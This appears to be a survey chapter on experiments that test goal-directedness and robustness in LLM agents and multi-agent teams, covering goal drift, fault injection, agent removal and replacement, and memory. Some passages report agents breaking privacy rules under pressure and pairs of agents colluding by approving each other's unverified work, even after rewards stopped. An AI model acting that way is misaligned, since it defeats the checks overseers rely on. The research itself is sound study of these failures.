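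They also built grids with two equally short paths to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had no preference between the paths. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a small difference for 100 pairs of runs. The path with the key is no longer than the other, so a model pursuing only the goal could take it every time. The detours in the grids without a door are better evidence that something besides the assigned goal affected the model. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, an observer could easily mistake a habit from training for a second goal, and an experimenter who adds a tempting object to a task should include a version without it.

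### Reading maps and plans inside the model

A model may make a wrong move because it is pursuing a different goal or because it has misread the grid. To find out which, Arghal and colleagues examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from the activations what was in each square, and it classified about 70% of the squares correctly. The resulting maps placed the goal and the model within two squares of their true positions on average, but showed walls poorly.

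The researchers then checked the model's moves against its decoded map of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, so the model may have been heading for the goal but misjudging where things were. But two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so even a map with random errors would make some wrong moves look right. The decoded maps also fit the model's moves less well than the real grids did, with an average of 82.5% of moves optimal on the decoded maps and 86.9% on the real ones. Allowing for several possible positions of the goal and the model improved the fit, but it also made more moves count as correct.

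Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. Using activations from just after the model finished reasoning, the decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It got all of the next five moves right in at most 7.3% of cases, still well above the 0.1% expected from guessing. The activations therefore contain traces of a plan, but little of it can be decoded beyond the first few moves. Reasoning also made the map harder to decode and the next move easier, as if the model had stopped tracking the whole grid once it had decided where to step.

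A probe can find information that the model never uses. Arghal and colleagues tried to rule this out by replacing activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's choice of moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The maps and plans they decoded with probes are correlated with the model's behaviour, but we don't know that they cause it.

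Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found stronger causal evidence in a different model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. They gave it a list of small programming tasks to complete in order and identified a set of attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier text) whose output indicates which task comes next. They then gave these heads a different list while the rest of the model received the original. In about 94% of cases, the model carried out the task from the substituted list, even in another programming language. The same substitution in randomly chosen heads worked once in 512 attempts.

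Sen Sharma and colleagues found evidence that the model kept re-reading the task list and comparing it with the code written so far. It did not seem to carry the goal forward in internal memory. If agents generally work this way, an agent can lose its assigned goal when the text stating that goal is removed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that they often compress their history to save space, which can silently erase instructions. An experimenter who sees an agent abandon its goal late in a run should first check whether the goal was still in the text.

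Both studies leave open how a model represents an unstated goal. Sen Sharma and colleagues used the same heads to describe rules that a prompt only implied through examples, and the descriptions were correct 36.2% of the time on average. They studied how a goal lasts over time rather than how it survives an obstacle, and they note that models of this size do not robustly persist when obstructed.

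### Goal drift over long runs

Over a long run, an agent may gradually depart from its assigned goal, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the text, gave the model a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Later messages gave the model reasons to act against that goal, but none directly told it to change the goal. For example, stakeholders in a pension fund might write that they needed higher profits.

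The main drift score compares two matched runs. If the model puts 80% of its available money into stocks that serve its goal in an undisturbed run, and 60% under pressure, the drift is 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds per setting. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for lower emissions. Adding that the assigned goal was the model's "one and only goal", and that it should completely ignore the other goal, almost eliminated the drift.

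A harder test required the model to pursue profit as a means to its environmental goal, and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so reliably. In 240 runs, it never drifted in how it invested new money, even after 64 trading quarters and more than 90,000 tokens of history. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. In general, the models were worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

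Arike and colleagues then investigated what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift mostly fell well below its original level, so the length of the text could explain little of it. When they instead replaced the models' earlier replies with gibberish, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

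In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation with newer models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B) and found almost no drift over 30 steps under the original pressure. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a simulated emergency room, where the goal was to put insured patients first, most of the models recovered after taking over in this way.

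The inherited history in the main trading test came from a single run of GPT-4o mini, so we don't know how often an ordinary handover would have this effect. The effect is still a concern for teams, where agents constantly continue each other's work, and testing each agent from a clean start would miss it.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more realistic software tasks. Each agent had to fulfil 12 requests while following a rule, such as passing on user records without anonymising them. In half the conditions, comments in the code argued against the rule. The study also reversed the rule and the comments, and ran every condition ten times. GPT-5 mini almost never broke the rule against anonymising without comments, but with them it broke the rule nearly every time by the end. When the rule required anonymising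 and the comments argued for raw data, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always followed the rule, while Grok Code Fast 1 often broke it.

An experiment that applied pressure in only one direction would have missed this asymmetry. GPT-5 mini would have looked either very susceptible or very resistant to pressure, depending on which rule the experimenter chose.

Some of this may not be drift. The most severe comments claimed that outside auditors had found a critical breach of privacy law, and a careful human engineer might well have started anonymising the data too, or at least stopped to ask. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review of testing methods, finds no standard criterion for distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation. Experimenters can partly avoid the problem by deciding before the run which new information would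 justify a change of course.

### When the agent is unable

Arghal and colleagues originally planned to hide parts of the grid so that the model would have to explore. On these grids, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, retraced its steps and walked towards dead ends it had already seen, although it usually moved towards the goal when it could see the whole grid. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. The researchers suspected that the models had little training in this kind of exploration. They dropped the hidden grids because they could not tell whether the mistakes came from inability or from a lack of goal-directedness.

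Closing the archive would likewise force the team of four to explore, which it did not have to do before. Long runs can also break down for reasons that have little to do with goals. *The Horizon Gap* reports that every model tested on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business with runs of more than 20 million tokens, gets stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovers. These breakdowns are not clearly related to how full the model's context window is.

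Everitt and colleagues' formula deals with the problem most directly, provided that the experimenter measures ability under the same disturbance. Suppose a fault makes the readings much noisier, and model A's towers shrink from 16.2 to 15.6 cm. The experimenter repeats the height-estimation subtask with the fault and finds that the attainable height has fallen from 16.8 to 15.9 cm. The new score is 0.6 / 0.9, which is still 0.67, so the model lost ability but used its remaining ability as fully as before. With the old attainable height, the score would have dropped to 0.6 / 1.8, or 0.33, and the model would have seemed less goal-directed.

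The correction works only for tasks that divide into subtasks, and only if the model understands how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues found that it usually did, although they had to add a hint that the first arrangement it thought of might not be the best. They also checked whether the longer text of a full task made the models worse at each step. The Gemini models generally did better when led through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation than on the full task, so the length of the text was not the main cause. A low score for the assigned goal does not mean that a model lacks goals, because a model that takes few measurements may be following another goal, such as keeping its answers short, which developers sometimes train models to do.

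The decoded maps can show that a model misread the grid. But a model with a perfect map might still be bad at finding a route through a maze, and its mistakes would then look like a lack of goal-directedness.

Studies of drift use the model's behaviour in another condition as evidence of its ability. This works well in Saebo and colleagues' privacy test. GPT-5 mini left records unanonymised when there were no comments, so it clearly could do so, and the pressure did not make this any harder. In Arike and colleagues' experiment, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from a simply stated profit goal, which is the opposite of what we would expect if inability were the cause.

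Other cases of drift are less clear. Saebo and colleagues found that some models increasingly broke a rule about passwords even without any pressure, but a second model that looked for deliberate violations found none, so the agents may have broken the rule unintentionally. In Menon and colleagues' longest takeover test, several models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions were explicit and the same models had managed it in other settings. But the instructions can affect the result, since GPT-5 mini did not fully follow the goal in an earlier takeover test until the researchers spelled out that its budget included the stocks it already held.

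An undisturbed run shows only that the agent can do the undisturbed task. For the team of four, the experimenter would also have to close the archive and give a researcher agent the sole task of finding the missing documents. If the agent can't find them, the team's failure is not evidence about the team's goal. If the agent finds them easily but doesn't look for them when working on a report, inability becomes a less likely explanation, though the agent may not have noticed that the archive was closed.

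## Fault-injection experiments on teams: altered messages, tools and prompts

Engineers have run experiments with thousands of deliberate faults to test whether teams of agents keep working when a message goes missing or a tool breaks. In these experiments, a team can lose something it normally depends on and still deliver the right result. That behaviour would interest someone looking for goals in such teams, although the engineers were not looking for them.

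### How a fault gets into a run

An experimenter can disturb a team without rewriting it by placing a small program, an interceptor, between two of its parts. The interceptor receives whatever one part sends and passes it on, delays it, changes it or drops it. In the team of four, an interceptor between a researcher and the planner could delete two of the five sources the researcher wrote up, so that the planner works from the remaining three. The agents' models and instructions stay the same, so any difference from a matched run comes from the missing sources or from chance.

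*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* presents a toolkit that lets experimenters write rules to select targets for faults, such as the planner's messages during one phase of the work. The software logs each fault next to the event it affected. Zhou and colleagues chose three points for injecting faults: the request for an agent to act, the observation returned by a tool, and the handoff of evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the final decision. They left the first message unchanged because losing it could stop the team from starting.

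Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built an interceptor for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The interceptor can answer a tool call with an error, change words in a real answer, delay the answer or never send it. AgentChaos, another fault injector, works on the connection between an agent and the server that runs its model, where it can cut short, garble or empty the model's replies. An experimenter can corrupt a prompt just by editing the text before the agent reads it.

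An interceptor could affect a team even when it injects no faults, for example by slowing messages down. Like Zhou and colleagues, Iannillo and colleagues sent fault-free runs through an idle interceptor, but they also ran every task without one. The idle interceptor made no significant difference, so they could attribute the damage in the other runs to the faults.

### Counting only the faults that arrived

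A scheduled fault may never happen, because the run can end first. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 faults in their main experiment. Of these, 15,882 reached their target, and the researchers excluded the other 318.

Runs that receive no planned fault can also differ from the rest. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, 55 of the 450 runs with planned faults (12.2%) received none. In 17 of these, the agents called no tools and answered without any evidence, yet the automated judge scored them well on task completion. When the researchers excluded all 55 runs, the average drop in task score rose from 60% to 67%. Including them would have counted agents that never encountered a fault as having withstood one.

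Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, had the same problem with single agents. Removing a tool partway through a task took effect in only 71% of runs, and renaming one of a tool's parameters in only 74%, because in the other runs the agent didn't call the affected tool after the change. Kraishan was right to exclude the runs where the fault had no effect, but the remaining runs are a selected group, since the agent's own choices led it to the fault. It would be fairer to compare them with clean runs in which the agent also called that tool.

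A network fault may also have no effect on the messages that agents receive. Zhou and colleagues injected faults such as lost data packets and delays into 3,600 runs and recorded no such effect in 36.0% of them.

Even when a fault reaches the agents, its effect can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. In Kraishan's experiment, two undisturbed runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, agents reached the same state as an undisturbed run 59.6% of the time, which is within that variation. The results for a renamed parameter and a wrong value were similar. Only a missing tool had a clear effect, lowering the figure to 39.9%. An experimenter with one clean run per task would have attributed the different endings in 40% of the timeout runs to the timeouts, even though 37% of undisturbed runs also end differently.

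### Faults that raise no alarm

Kraishan tested three pairs of models, each with one reasoning and one standard model, from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The agents treated a tool's output as a problem in 91.3% of runs when it was an error message, and in 58.8% when it was a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem 26.8% of the time when the tool had worked correctly, so both figures include some false alarms.

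The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the standard models, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two kinds of model recovered about equally often. An observer therefore can't infer that an agent has noticed a fault from a change in its next action.

The results of such tests depend heavily on the mix of faults. In the protocol of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), 90% of the injected faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network failures, all of which come with an error the agent can read. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix on 57,240 discussion threads from public software projects, and 19.1% of their faults alter an answer without any error message. An agent that only reacts to error messages would look much more robust in the first test than in the second.

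Teams can also miss faults that later cause them to fail. Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for 8,335 failed runs, and 20.7% of these failures were silent, meaning that the team carried on without any immediate sign of trouble and failed later. The share was 76.2% when a message had lost part of its content, and zero when the evidence never arrived or missed its deadline. AgentChaos likewise found that cutting a model's reply to 30% of its length did the most damage, and that attempts to diagnose this fault were right only 4.3% of the time.

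A team can't work around an obstacle that none of its agents has noticed, so a silent failure is poor evidence that the team lacked the goal.

### Fifteen faults in three systems

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, tested 15 types of fault, injected in three ways. Four types edit prompts to give an agent two conflicting roles, order it to trust another agent unconditionally, or make the user's request contradictory or vague. Eight alter what an agent produces or remembers during the run, for example by inserting a false fact, adding a step that needs a non-existent tool, or deleting part of the conversation history. The other three change how messages are delivered but not their content. They send a message back to its sender, many times to the same recipient, or to agents that have no use for it.

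The researchers injected these faults into three existing systems. MetaGPT writes software with a chain of specialised agents that also share a pool of past messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends bad answers back for another round. Camel pairs a "user" agent with an "assistant" agent, here to shop on a simulated website. Each system ran once with GPT-5 and once with DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model. The main measure, a robustness score, is the share of tasks solved without a fault that the system still solved with one. The ranges below cover both models.

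| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Unworkable plan | 44–56% | over 89% |
| Conflicting roles for one agent | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague request | at most 14% | 17–41% |
| Order to trust another agent unconditionally | 0% | 6–71% |

Jia and colleagues credit Table-Critic's closed loop for its advantage over MetaGPT, which reaches about 45 percentage points for unworkable plans. In MetaGPT, a bad plan goes straight to the agents that write and test the code, whereas Table-Critic's judge can reject a bad result and require another attempt. The explanation is plausible, but the two systems also do different work, and a bad plan may do more harm in programming than in reading a table. Running Table-Critic without its judge would measure the loop's effect directly. Each task also had only one run per condition, so the scores include some of the ordinary variation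 that Kraishan measured.

Jia and colleagues then sorted the recoveries into four tiers according to what produced them:

- **Mechanism:** the structure of the system, such as a critique loop or an automatic retry. When a tool call was wrong, these defences responded in at least 85% of tasks and always repaired the call, and more than 61% of those tasks succeeded.
- **Rule:** fixed code, such as a filter for duplicate messages. MetaGPT's rules caught every repeated, looping or misdirected message, and more than 93% of the tasks succeeded.
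- **Prompt:** the instructions that define each agent's role. Their value depended on the fault. With conflicting roles, success ranged from 24% to 91%, but an order to trust another agent unconditionally reduced it to zero in both MetaGPT and Camel.
- **Reasoning:** an agent's own recognition that something is wrong. This was the main defence against false facts and faulty requests. The researchers recorded such a response in every affected task, yet MetaGPT solved at most 14% of the tasks with faulty requests, so a response is a long way from a recovery.

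These tiers are useful for studying goals. A retry or a duplicate filter works the same way whatever the team is trying to achieve, so a recovery that depends on one is not evidence of a goal. A recovery may be evidence of one if an agent works out what has gone wrong and finds a remedy.

### When a stronger model does worse

GPT-5 usually coped better with faults that required judgment. When MetaGPT received a false fact, for example, its robustness score was 45.34% with GPT-5 and 23.29% with DeepSeek-V3. The ranking reversed in Table-Critic when Jia and colleagues told the judge to accept another agent's answers without checking them, and then inserted errors into those answers. The score was 6.32% with GPT-5 and 70.61% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 followed the instruction and accepted the errors, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and challenged the answers.

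Unlike a lost message, this fault changes the judge's assignment, which matters for a study of goals. GPT-5 did what its new prompt required, as we would expect if each agent pursues the goal in its own instructions. It gave no sign of putting the team's purpose, a correct answer, above those instructions. DeepSeek-V3 seems more loyal to the team, but it may just follow instructions less reliably. Adding a harmless instruction, such as to end each verdict with a particular word, would test this. If DeepSeek-V3 ignored that instruction just as often, its disobedience would have nothing to do with the team's goal.

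Iannillo and colleagues also compared two open models from OpenAI and found that the larger, gpt-oss-120B, kept no greater share of its normal score under tool faults than gpt-oss-20B. The larger model finished 91.1% of its faulted runs and the smaller one 95.6%, but this difference could be due to chance. The result shows that size doesn't guarantee robustness, but two models from one family are too few to show that size reduces it.

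### A second copy of the evidence

The study by Zhou and colleagues is the largest of these experiments, with more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks ranging from online shopping to software repair. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in failure. Some failures would not be obvious to a user, because in some tasks the answer also had to rest on evidence that the team was supposed to deliver. One run gave the correct answer but counted as failed because three required pieces of evidence were missing.

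The researchers compared three topologies. In a sequential team, a worker sends evidence to a verifier, which passes it to a deciding agent. In a hierarchical team, a supervisor verifies the worker's evidence and decides. A flat team keeps the sequential path but also sends the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent, and the interceptor does not alter this second copy. Under faults, flat teams succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

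Nearly all of this advantage came from the second copy. When the evidence handoff failed completely, the flat teams' success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the other teams'. When the fault hit the request or the tool's observation, before there were two copies, the difference was less than 0.7 points. In a follow-up, the flat teams succeeded in every faulted run, although an agent had accepted bad evidence in 97.2% of them. The teams succeeded because a good copy of the evidence arrived by another route, not because the agents overcame the fault.

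Zhou and colleagues also extended the fault to more communication paths in steps, with 18 runs per condition. The flat teams succeeded in every run when the fault corrupted only the main handoff, and also when it corrupted both the handoff and attempts to resend the evidence. They failed in every run when it corrupted every path, including the direct one.

Changing the topology also helped far more than changing the model. Across 1,408 faulted cases that the researchers could compare, switching to the flat topology rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching between DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. The two changes mostly rescued different cases. The comparison favored the topology change, however, because only the flat topology supplied the missing evidence. A more capable model might have asked for that evidence again if the workflow had allowed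 it. In the 110 runs that the researchers examined from one group of tasks, no agent called a tool after the failed handoff.

In tasks on a website's administration pages, the worker inspects tables in a loop, so it can receive another table after one goes missing. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 DeepSeek runs in which one such observation went missing. The team later received another table in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed. The worker may have looked again because it still needed the information, which would be some evidence of a goal, or the loop may have fetched the next table regardless. The number of tables in the matched clean runs would help to distinguish these explanations.

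Results from AgentChaos also suggest that a team's structure affects how well it withstands faults. When the model's replies contained faults, MapCoder, which passes work along a pipeline, lost 46 to 49 percentage points on a programming benchmark with each of four models, while the three other teams lost 15 to 24. The developers report that the systems ranked in the same order with all four models, but in their figures MapCoder is always last and the order of the others changes. The sturdier designs lost their advantage when every model call failed, much as the flat teams did when the fault reached every path.

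In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared team structures using two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They introduced faults with AutoTransform, which rewrites an agent's instructions so that it makes subtle mistakes, and AutoInject, which inserts mistakes into an agent's messages. Performance fell least in hierarchical teams, by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in linear ones.

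The newer results, in which the hierarchical teams did badly, don't necessarily contradict this, because "hierarchical" means different things in the two studies. In the hierarchical teams of Huang and colleagues, an agent at the top compares answers from several agents that did the same subtask. The supervisor in the newer experiment has only one worker, so it has nothing to compare. In both studies, the most robust team was the one that had another version of the information it needed.

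### Detours that reach the same result

Teams can also recover by changing what they do. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for such changes in 32 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions. They corrupted the text, tables or images that the agents obtained from files attached to each task, and compared each corrupted run with a clean one.

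They first reduced each log to a list of bare events, such as the coordinator choosing an agent or a tool call failing. They then counted the fewest events they needed to add, remove or replace to turn one list into the other, and divided that count by the length of the longer list. For example, if a clean run has three events and the disturbed run has those three plus six more, the distance is 6/9, or 0.67. Identical lists have a distance of 0. The average distance between repeated clean runs of 20 tasks was only 0.05, so ordinary variation explains little of a large difference. The first event that differs marks the point where the disturbance began to change what the team did.

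Mazhar and colleagues made 614 such comparisons with three models, GPT-5-mini, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B. In 40.3% of them, the team took a different path to the same result, and in 39.9% both the path and the result changed. In another 15.3%, the team followed its usual path to a different result, which an observer watching only the sequence of steps would have missed. Neither changed in the remaining 4.5%.

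About half of the runs that changed path reached the same result as the clean run, compared with 23% of the runs that did not change path. Changing path might help, or agents might change path mainly when the damage is easy to see and repair. The clean run's result was not necessarily correct.

These detours are the closest that the fault-injection studies come to showing a team work around an obstacle. In one case, stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells lengthened a run from three steps to nine, as the agents repeated calculations and checked facts before reaching the original answer. But the designers had given the team an agent for validating data and a coordinator that could call on it, so the team may have been using a repair process built for this purpose.

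*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) checks only the final state, such as whether the agent has booked the right flight. This suits a study of goals, because an agent can pass by any route. Gupta tested single agents on 20 tasks. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the requests contained paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 tool faults, and one that reflects on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52, a difference that could be due to chance.

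### Twenty-five copies of one model

In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) gave the same maths problem to up to 25 copies of one model and took the most common answer. The copies exchanged no messages, so they were barely a team, but the experiment shows the effect of redundancy without cooperation. The researchers tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and added stray punctuation or typing errors to the problems.

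Average accuracy rose from 65.8% with one copy to 77.4% with 25, and most of the gain came from the first five. But common human misspellings in the prompt lowered accuracy by about 8%, however many copies voted. Voting corrects mistakes that the copies make independently, but every copy reads the same misspelled prompt. Alavi and colleagues suggest that the misspellings push all the copies toward the same wrong answer, which then wins the vote.

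In one of their examples, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. The misspelled version replaced "she" with "the" and garbled the words around the four eggs. The model treated the three eggs as eaten by the ducks, left out the four for baking and answered $26. The typo changed the meaning of the problem, so the mistake is not purely a failure to cope with noise, and a careful human reader might have made it too.

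To test a team's redundancy, an experimenter therefore has to know what its members share. In the team of four, either researcher could replace the other if one crashed. But if they run on the same model and the planner garbles the question, both may search for the wrong thing.

### Separating a spare path from a goal

All these experiments measure how reliably a system performs an assigned task. A spare path is often enough to explain a team's recovery, and redundancy was one of the five explanations we compared earlier for a blocked route. To distinguish redundancy from the pursuit of a goal, the experimenter has to disable every spare path the designers built but leave open another route that the agents would have to find for themselves.

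The 18 flat runs in which the fault reached every path showed that the earlier successes depended on the second copy. They could not test the team's commitment to its goal, because even a fully committed team would have failed with no working route.

In the team of four, suppose the interceptor deletes the notes from a researcher's message to the planner. The planner can still find them in the shared folder. The experimenter therefore adds a condition that also removes the notes from the folder but leaves the original web pages online, and another that blocks access to those pages too.

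| Condition | If only spare copies protect the team | If the agents pursue a correct report |
|---|---|---|
| Notes missing from the message | Good report | Good report |
| Notes also missing from the folder | Bad report | Good report after a new search |
| Web pages also closed | Bad report | No complete report, but perhaps an honest account of the gap |

The second row separates the two explanations, and the third confirms that the team's success in the second depended on the web pages. The experimenter would also have to check that no prompt or program tells the team to search again when notes are missing. The checker's job is to send bad drafts back, so a new search that starts before the checker has objected is better evidence than one that follows a rejection.

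Two more comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. The experimenter can count how often the agents search twice in clean runs with the same pages open, and can test a researcher agent alone, as with the closed archive, to see whether it can recover the lost sources. If it can, and the team searches again far more often when the notes are missing, redundancy no longer explains the recovery. Even then, the best explanation might be that the planner was carrying out the user's request and the researchers were following its orders.

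## Experiments that change who is in the group and how its members communicate

The fault-injection experiments kept every agent in place and corrupted the information it received. Other experiments change the team itself by removing an agent, replacing it, wiping its memory or closing the channel it uses to communicate with the others. If a group has a goal of its own, that goal should persist through at least some of these changes, but a habit that each member has individually could persist too.

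### Leaving out one agent at a time

The simplest way to measure an agent's contribution is to run the team without it and see how far the score falls. This method, called leave-one-out scoring, underrates agents that can stand in for each other. Suppose the team of four (a planner, two researchers and a checker) delivers a good report 80% of the time if it has the planner and at least one researcher, and never otherwise. Removing one researcher doesn't change the success rate, so each researcher scores zero, even though the team would always fail if both were removed.

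The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, deals with this by adding the agents one at a time in every possible order and averaging the improvement each makes when it joins. Three agents can join in six orders. The planner's arrival produces the improvement in four of them, and each researcher's arrival produces it in one.

| Agent | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 80 | 53.3 |
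| Researcher 1 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Researcher 2 | 0 | 13.3 |

Lu and colleagues compared the two methods on teams of GPT-5.4 agents. The methods usually ranked the agents in a similar order, with average correlations between 0.66 and 0.82, and leave-one-out scoring used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50 on a set of office tasks where two agents had the same role. To save computation, the researchers also tried asking a language model what would happen if an agent were missing. On a planning benchmark, its answers were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted that the smaller team would succeed when the team actually failed.

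Removing an agent can have the opposite effect from replacing its model. In a medical team that Lu and colleagues audited, replacing the models behind three agents raised the team's ethics score by 4 percentage points without lowering its diagnostic accuracy. Removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points, so a role can be useful even if the model that fills it does harm.

An agent's contribution also depends on when it acts, as Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. In the team of four, a checker that reads the researchers' notes before the planner starts writing can prevent a bad draft, while one that reads the finished report can only send it back. Removing the checker would therefore harm the two versions by different amounts. A rerun without the checker also changes what all the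 later agents read. To avoid reruns, Jiang and colleagues trace which agents supplied the content of a single completed run. In a medical team of three agents, this gave a ranking close to that from Shapley values (correlation 0.81) with 85.7% fewer model calls. In more complex teams, some agents supplied little of the content but caused a large failure when Jiang and colleagues disturbed them.

A shared memory can change the Shapley values of a team's members even when the models stay the same. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a system in which agents of different sizes bid for tasks by proposing plans. With a shared memory, the largest model's Shapley value fell and those of the smaller models generally rose.

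These scores measure contributions to a result that the experimenter chose, so they don't show whose goal the team is pursuing. Watching what the remaining agents do is more informative, since a group with a collective goal should take over the missing agent's work if it can. In *PublicAgent* (2025), a system that analyses public data, removing the agent that finds the data or the one that analyses it caused complete failure, while removing the agent that interprets the question or the one that writes the report only made the answers worse. In each case, the other agents could not make up for the loss. *DRAMA* (2025) presents a framework for teams whose membership changes and tests it by cutting teams from five agents to three. All the comparison systems failed because they could not reassign the unfinished tasks. Teams using the framework succeeded, but its designers had built it to reassign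 tasks.

### Replacing an agent or its memory

Replacing an agent usually changes both the agent and the experience it can draw on. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) separates these changes in simulated worlds where the researchers knew what each agent ought to pass on. With all six models, a chain of eight agents, each leaving a short note for the next, ended up where a single agent had been after about four of the same "lives". Most of the loss arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous one; changing the agent was not the cause. An agent that could read the full record wrote the same kind of note, which recovered most of what had been lost.

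A newcomer may also fit badly with its partners. *TeamTR* (2026) trained three Qwen models as a team and then replaced the smallest with a larger, newer one. The team's score on a mathematics test immediately fell by 18%, then recovered gradually as training continued. Adapting the newcomer to the team beforehand largely prevented the drop, so the problem was probably poor fit rather than a lack of ability.

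*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) separates the effect of an agent's habits from the effects of its partner and its memory. Two agents each inspect a piece of code and then accept or reject the other's work. A rule permits acceptance only after an agent has read its partner's complete log. The logs run to at least 2,000 characters, but the agents have only two rounds of 200-character messages, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. Accepting usually earns a reward, and many pairs eventually began to accept each other's unverified work, which Cahyono calls collusion. Cahyono saved 15 histories of colluding pairs for each of three models (GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) and resumed each one under different conditions.

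After receiving a notice that the rewards had stopped, the pairs still colluded in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes respectively. They seem to have kept a shared aim after its original purpose was gone. Cahyono then replaced one of the two agents with a fresh one, again without rewards. The newcomer never accepted unverified work, but its partner still did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every history.

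Another change is stronger evidence against a shared aim. Cahyono lifted the limit on messages, so that the agents could send complete logs, and made one agent's work faulty. The colluding partners accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. Pairs committed to passing each other's work should have accepted far more. Each agent seems instead to have learned to accept a summary when it can't get the full log, and its own memory is enough to explain that habit.

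If the rewards continued, collusion often returned after a replacement. With Gemini, it returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 histories when one experienced partner remained, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. The newcomer had a reward to learn from and its partner was already accepting, so the return of collusion does not by itself show that the group recruited the newcomer.

Agents can form some of the same relationships again when a simulation is rerun, even without an assigned goal. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave 50 agents based on Qwen3.5-122B personas and memories but no goal, placed them in a simulated social network, and ran the same simulation ten times. The agents first wrote to many others and then concentrated on a few lasting partners. A substantial number of the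 same pairs formed again in other runs, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability could explain. The finding may not generalise, since it passed the strictest test only with the original combination of model and personas.

Alisch and colleagues also exchanged personas or memories between agents. In 20 such pairs, either exchange moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, and memory had a slightly larger effect. Replacing an agent but keeping its memory may therefore preserve much of the old agent's behaviour. It would be safer to test both the new agent with the old memory and the old agent with an empty one.

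### Coordination without conversation

Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages. Riedl had groups of ten agents play a game in which each agent guesses a number from 0 to 50 and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents are playing.

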